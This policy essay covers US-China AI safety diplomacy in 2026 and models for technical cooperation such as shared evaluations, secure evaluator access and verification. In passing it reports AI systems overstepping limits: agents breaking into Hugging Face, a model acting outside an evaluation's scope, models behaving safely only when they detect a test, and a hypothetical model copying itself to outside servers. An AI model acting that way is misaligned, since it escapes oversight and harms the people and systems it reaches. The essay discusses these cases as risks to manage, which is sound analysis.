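*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their May 2026 summit in Beijing but did not set one up. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that both claimed "stability" in their relationship but meant different things by it, which Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity".

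AI accidents over the summer gave both countries more reason to talk. Besides the American cases, testers found a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes. But distrust was also growing. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. China denied the accusation. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

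On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although this was the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

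Xi then visited Washington. The White House published a list of results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
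| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

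The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports Washington's announcement that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Four days later, Trump signed an order making the new term official in the US in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Technical writers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and no country has reported an incident with such a system. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the difference should do little harm unless someone later uses it as an excuse not to report an incident.

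Neither text includes the American proposal's condition that an incident must threaten national security. The channel could therefore cover much more or much less than Bessent had suggested, depending on what each side counts as an incident.

Describing American plans for the dialogue on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a real addition because China is outside the Network, and it would not require either side to show the other a model. But Bessent was stating an expectation in a prepared speech, and the September texts mention only an exchange of views.

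### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure "that AI always remains under human control". The article reports no agreement to do this, and it doesn't mention military decisions or the new dialogue and channel.

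Xi's phrase is broader than Bessent's because it covers all AI, and "control" sounds stricter than "involved". For example, an officer who approves 200 targets an hour is involved in each decision but may not be in control of it, because he or she has only 18 seconds per target.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first applied it to "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but satisfy the last. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

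Joe Biden obtained a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words. Biden's officials had also held talks on AI with China in Geneva that May, though a second round never followed. Trump therefore didn't need a hawk's reputation to get Xi to talk about human control. He may have needed it less than Nixon did anyway, since neither the channel nor the Shenzhen understanding requires the United States to give up anything a critic could easily point to.

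### What officials still have to settle

A working channel needs people to answer it, a rule for when to use it and a plan for what happens next, but the September texts specify none of these. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis if they had designated contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures.

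The United States and the Soviet Union answered the same questions for nuclear accidents in 1971, during Nixon's presidency.

| | Nuclear accidents, 1971 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | An accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war | "Incidents", undefined |
| How to send it | The hotline between Washington and Moscow, if urgent | A channel that officials have yet to describe |
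| What must follow | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless or destroy it | Nothing stated |

A similar rule for AI would have to specify what a government must do if an agent running on its territory attacks the other country. The government could promise, for example, to find the operator, stop the agent and preserve the records.

Staffing could be a problem on both sides. Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither government has said which agency will run the channel. The person on duty would need to understand a technical report quickly and be able to reach someone with the power to act on it. Private companies would usually learn of an incident first, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, described their absence from the plan as a gap. In July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so an American official could not have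 warned Beijing during that time.

Speed matters because a late explanation is hard to believe. Suppose American officials find an AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is a 30% chance that it escaped by accident from a Chinese laboratory and a 70% chance that China sent it deliberately. If they complain and China replies that it was an accident, they learn almost nothing, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. But suppose China would send an unprompted warning after half of accidents and only 5% of deliberate attacks, since a warning helps the victim. Receiving one would then raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident from 30% to 81%.

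Both governments also have to use the channel. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A telephone line already existed in 2023, so better equipment would not have helped. When the public is angry at a rival, a nationalist government may lose support if it is seen answering politely. A line between technical staff could reduce that risk, because they could exchange facts without a public announcement.

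### New limits on chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

Bessent denied that the rivalry would affect the understanding on military AI. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two countries can cooperate on safety while competing for the lead, as long as the safety agreement requires so little of them. A country can warn its rival about an escaped AI agent and still refuse to sell that rival chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline while building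 more missiles.

Another reading, based on Kreps and her colleagues' argument, is that the chip limits helped win support for the summit by reassuring Americans who distrust China. The timing fits, but the administration may simply have been responding to pressure over a scandal at Nvidia that same month. The restrictions also make cooperation harder because they give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow AI development is meant to keep China behind. China would be unlikely to accept a limit on those terms.

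### What the two leaders have and have not agreed

Crisis communication is the most these agreements can offer so far, and it could be valuable. Sun points out that a notification system can work without strategic trust as long as each side recognizes that both are vulnerable. Both countries lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack, and even strongly nationalist governments can want to avoid that. Warning a rival about an escaped agent is therefore usually not a prisoner's dilemma, unlike complying with a limit.

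Neither the United States nor China has accepted any limit on its models' capabilities. Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development shortly before Xi's visit and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund. So the hawk's advantage has not been seriously tested on AI. A serious test would require a president with a hawkish reputation to ask Americans to accept a burdensome limit that China had also accepted.

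The Shenzhen understanding has no means of verification, and adding one would be difficult. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos in 1972, but they cannot show whether a person or a computer approved a drone strike. A government could also remove the approval step from its software within minutes of an inspector leaving. Inspectors would need to see records of real military decisions, which neither country is likely to show the other.

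A channel between two governments gives other countries no rights. If an American or Chinese AI agent attacked a German hospital, neither September text would require anyone to tell Germany. This limit appears to suit the US government. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who made it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called their pattern of contact the most valuable strategic asset in the U.S.-China relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*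 (2026). Nixon's and Reagan's treaties remained in force for decades after they left office, partly because the Senate had approved detailed texts that their successors could apply. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and unless officials write down how the channel works before then, the next president will inherit little more than a promise to set one up.

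## Arrangements that can last through nationalist periods

The American and Chinese incident channel may not outlast the two leaders who agreed to it. Technical cooperation has sometimes been more durable. The telegraph union, for example, survived wars between its members. The most useful precedent for AI is a group of seismologists who spent twenty years working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. For most of that time, their governments were not ready to negotiate one.

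### Preparing methods before a treaty

Disputes over what instruments could detect helped delay a full ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss whether instruments could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they considered a network of about 170 stations. The Soviet side estimated that it would leave 20 events in doubt each year, while the American side estimated 100. By 1959 experts were interpreting the same data along national lines, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

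After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, were convinced that occasional gatherings would never settle questions about detecting nuclear tests. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one in July 1976 and asked it to design a system for exchanging seismic data, not to decide whether to ban tests. A Swede chaired the group and a Norwegian was its secretary. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined.

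The seismologists first agreed that every station would routinely send a short summary of each tremor, with details such as its arrival time and strength, and would supply the full recording only if another country asked for it. They then tested the system on a growing scale. In 1984 they exchanged mostly summaries, over the telex links that weather services used. In 1991 they added full recordings and analysed the data at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third test began in 1995 with a single prototype centre, and more than 50 countries took part. The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without accusing one another of anything.

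This work continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Members unanimously adopted the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* in 1984, months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that governments drew heavily on the group's results when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. All three worked on the monitoring system and have reason to think well of it, but it went on to detect the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests.

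Monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has lasted better than the political commitment it was meant to support. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep supplying data.

A similar group for AI could agree on how to run tests and report results, and practise on models whose weights are public. It would face two problems that the seismologists did not. Countries could check one another's seismic reports because instruments in Norway can detect an explosion in Nevada, but foreign instruments cannot record what a model does on a private server. A good test of an AI model can also be out of date within months, while earthquakes behave much as they did in 1976.

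No existing body quite fits the role, since the Network lacks China and its recent tests had no visible American participation.

### Accepting another country's results

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts tests done by another country's bodies instead of repeating them. This could work even where a government refuses to let foreigners handle its companies' models, because its own institute can do most of the testing. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Mutual recognition would help developers, who could otherwise face much the same test many times.

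The Common Criteria, a computer security arrangement dating from the late 1990s, is a precedent. About thirty countries, including the United States, Japan and India but not China or Russia, accept one another's security certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. Even friendly governments were reluctant to rely on foreign testers for the hardest checks, and in 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now have to accept certificates only from the less demanding levels of testing, unless the product meets requirements they wrote together.

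*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that bodies such as ISO write common evaluation methods and that national authorities accredit the evaluators who use them. A nationalist government should find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because it would keep control of its own evaluators.

Suppose a company in country A has a private model. A's institute has secret hacking tasks, and B's institute has secret questions about biological weapons. Both governments want to know about both dangers, but A won't let the model leave the country and neither institute will show the other its questions. They could proceed as follows:

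1. The institutes publish a common procedure that fixes the number of tasks, the computing power for each attempt and the method of scoring.
2. Both try the procedure on an open-weight model with harmless public tasks, and correct their software until their scores agree.
3. A's institute gives the private model 200 hacking tasks. It completes 124 of them, or 62%, with a likely range of 55% to 69%.
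4. B's institute sends its biology questions in encrypted form to a sealed computer in A, where the company loads the model. The computer releases only a score and then erases everything else.
5. An auditor from a third country that both trust inspects the sealed computer beforehand and later checks 20 of the 200 hacking transcripts, chosen at random, without taking copies.
6. The institutes exchange scores, and each government applies its own threshold.

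If B demands extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on hacking, it can act on A's result, because the whole likely range is above 50%. If the score had been 52%, the range would have been 45% to 59%, and B would have had to ask A to run more tasks.

B also needs some protection against a dishonest result. To lower the score from 62% to 50%, A's institute would have to record 24 successes as failures. A random sample of 20 transcripts would contain at least one of these about 93% of the time. The audit would be much less likely to expose an institute that had made little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

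Even an honest institute can be wrong. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can recognise a test could appear harmless during it and behave differently in use. If every country relies on the same institute, they will all repeat its mistakes. They could reduce this risk by having a second institute repeat a few of the tests.

Secrecy about methods is a more immediate obstacle. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the American framework for testing frontier models was still largely secret in September 2026, even after a request from the campaign group Protect Democracy had produced 132 pages of records. Other countries can recognise a government's results without seeing its test questions, but their institutes can't judge a result without knowing how the evaluators obtained it.

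### Giving outside evaluators secure access

The sealed computer in this example is one of several ways to let outsiders test a model without letting them steal it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give a fuller list in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI and drawing on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. They use three levels of access that other researchers proposed, and match the dangers of each kind of access with precautions.

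| Level | What the evaluator can do | One danger | One precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers | Training a copycat model on the answers | Limits on queries and a review of the logs |
| Grey-box | See some internal data and retrain the model in limited ways | Weakening the safeguards | Retraining only in an isolated environment |
| White-box | Examine the weights, training data and internal documents | Theft of the whole model | Secure computers that block any export |

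Permission to change a model's internal parts is the most dangerous, because an evaluator could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. But every level of access carries some risk, so Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions for all of them, such as passwords that expire when a test ends. Meta lacked adequate protection when it sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone put the full model on a public file-sharing network.

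National statistics offices have used a similar approach for decades. They let researchers analyse confidential records in secure facilities, and staff check the results before anyone takes them out.

In the earlier inspection example, a deal worked when inspectors learned secrets worth 2 units but failed when they learned secrets worth 6. Secure access aims to reduce the value of the secrets inspectors learn from 6 to 2 without making the inspection less likely to find a problem. It is still at an early stage. The severity ratings in the RUSI framework rest largely on expert judgement, and Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators rather than government ones, so AI safety institutes would have to adapt it.

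Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators control what they publish and receive no payment that depends on their findings. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

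Giving foreign evaluators the same access as employees would not have protected them from the American export controls of June 2026, which applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Security measures can reassure a government that fears leaks, but not one that objects to foreigners as such. They also make it easier to tell which objection a government has, because a government that still refuses access when little can leak has to give another reason.

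### Choosing subjects that give rivals little advantage

Countries can also avoid the fear of helping a rival by working together on subjects where a rival would gain little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four subjects for the risk that joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

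| Subject | Main worry |
|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | A rival could build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance later |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | A country could shape them to suit its own companies |
| Shared computers and software | A partner could use them to build something harmful |
| Methods of testing models | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance could improve a rival's models |

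The researchers judge the first two subjects easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two. They do not rule out joint testing, since checking a model for biased answers reveals much less than checking whether it can attack a network. But it can be hard to know in advance what will help a rival. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, and some developers later built the same instruction into their products.

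Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets, and that both countries were safer if neither set off a bomb by accident. For the same reason, AI developers could share a method for stopping a runaway agent.

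After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a common list of research priorities for AI safety. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. No contributor had an American government affiliation. The priorities included better tests for models that can tell when they are being tested, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. The contributors argued that such research often benefits every country with little harm to its competitive position.

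The list is not binding on any government, and the Singapore meetings are the kind of occasional gathering that Dahlman and Israelsson found inadequate in 1973. A standing group with a mandate from governments could turn some of the priorities into methods that countries have tested together.

The safest subjects for cooperation may also be the least useful. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but deliberately leave out most of the benefits, so a subject could appear low-risk in their analysis only because nobody cares about it. Verification is a clear exception, since limits on AI will be hard to sustain without it.

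### Verifying an agreement about AI

Inspectors usually learn less by checking a claim than by investigating freely. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew beforehand how much detail the pictures would show. An AI agreement could work similarly, with a government declaring certain facts and inspectors confirming only those.

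| Claim | How to check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre has no more than a declared number of chips | Inspectors count them and trace some shipments | Possible now, though visitors may also see the security arrangements |
| An evaluator used the agreed model and questions | A sealed computer records what ran | Early demonstrations |
| A model learned from a stated set of data | Mathematical checks on training records | Research |
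| Chips did no more training than their owner declared | Tamper-proof devices in or near the chips | Early research |
| A model will never do something dangerous | Mathematical proof | Far off for complex agents |

Inspectors can sometimes rule out a violation of an AI agreement by counting chips, without seeing any code. Suppose an agreement requires countries to announce any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Running nonstop, the chips would need about 116 days to reach the limit. If inspectors confirmed the number of chips and knew that the site had opened 90 days ago, they could rule out a violation there. They could not rule out a training run that used several sites, or a data centre that the government had never declared.

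After 116 days they would need to know what the chips had been doing, which is the least advanced area of the research. A measuring device has to withstand tampering by its owner, and designing one may require chip details that companies keep secret. Whoever builds the device could also hide a flaw in it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults. These checks would matter a great deal to China if the device came from the United States, and to the United States if it came from China.

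American and Soviet scientists worked together on a similar problem in 1988, when each side brought instruments to the other's nuclear test site and measured an explosion there. This helped the two governments agree on how to verify an older treaty that limited the size of underground tests, and both ratified the treaty in 1990.

Good verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The Open Skies Treaty used fixed cameras to address the fear of unlimited spying, but the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

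### Planning together for a crisis

Safety policies for frontier models mostly aim to prevent accidents. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies and governments have done much less to prepare for the accidents they fail to prevent, so they may not seriously discuss a joint response until an emergency is under way.

He proposes a register of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority running the register would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and exercises would test them.

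Suppose a model from country A copies itself to a data centre in country B. The model's developer plans to ask the cloud company to delete the copy within an hour, while B's police plan to seize the servers as evidence. Both plans are reasonable, but because they conflict, the model could keep running while lawyers argue, or the only record of how it escaped could be deleted. If the two governments had compared plans beforehand, they could have agreed to disconnect the servers and then copy their data.

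Coordination can fail because parties don't know what others will do, as well as because they are poorly organised. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. He thinks this was partly because they were uncertain what others would do. AI developers and governments don't know where the danger threshold is either, but they could at least tell one another how they would respond.

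Precedents include the health regulations and the nuclear notification system, where countries agreed beforehand on who reports what. They also show that governments under pressure may not follow the plan. Mengesha suggests requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act, but no international authority could easily impose that on the United States or China. Companies may prefer vague plans that preserve their freedom, and governments may worry that a detailed plan would reveal their weaknesses to a rival. Two countries could start by comparing plans for a few scenarios that threaten both.

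### Two criticisms of technical cooperation

Critics can reasonably object that these arrangements avoid the hard question of whether any country will hold back a model that its rival might build. The seismologists' experience partly supports them. By the late 1960s monitoring was already as good as governments had wanted in 1963, but the comprehensive test ban took nearly thirty more years because governments lacked the will to stop testing for most of that time. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty.

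But when the political will appeared in the 1990s, negotiators finished the treaty in under three years. They could hardly have done so if they had first had to invent the monitoring system and persuade fifty countries to try it. If a serious AI accident made leaders willing to accept limits, their interest might last only a year or two, so the methods would already have to be ready. Preparing them costs little compared with developing frontier models, though it takes up scarce experts' time.

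Technical work can also take away a government's excuse for refusing an agreement. A government can always claim that nobody could verify the agreement, but that claim is harder to sustain when its own scientists have helped show that verification is possible. It can still refuse, but it then has to defend the refusal on political grounds.

The other criticism is that cooperation lends respectability to governments that don't intend to restrain themselves. A government could point to its scientists' work abroad as proof of responsibility while its companies raced ahead, much as both superpowers sent experts to Geneva while they went on testing bombs. Nobody has measured how much this shields a government from criticism. Refusing to cooperate would not slow the race either, and it would end contact with the foreign experts most likely to understand the danger and warn their own leaders.

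Political interference in a country's AI safety institute threatens mutual recognition much more than joint research. A country that recognises a foreign test result is vouching for the institute that produced it, whereas a paper by American and Chinese scientists doesn't certify that anything is safe. If a government replaced its institute's experts with loyalists, the institute's certificates would look the same as before. Countries that recognise one another's tests should therefore review each other's institutes regularly and agree in advance on when to suspend recognition. The terms for suspension will be much easier to negotiate before any government has given the others a reason to use them.
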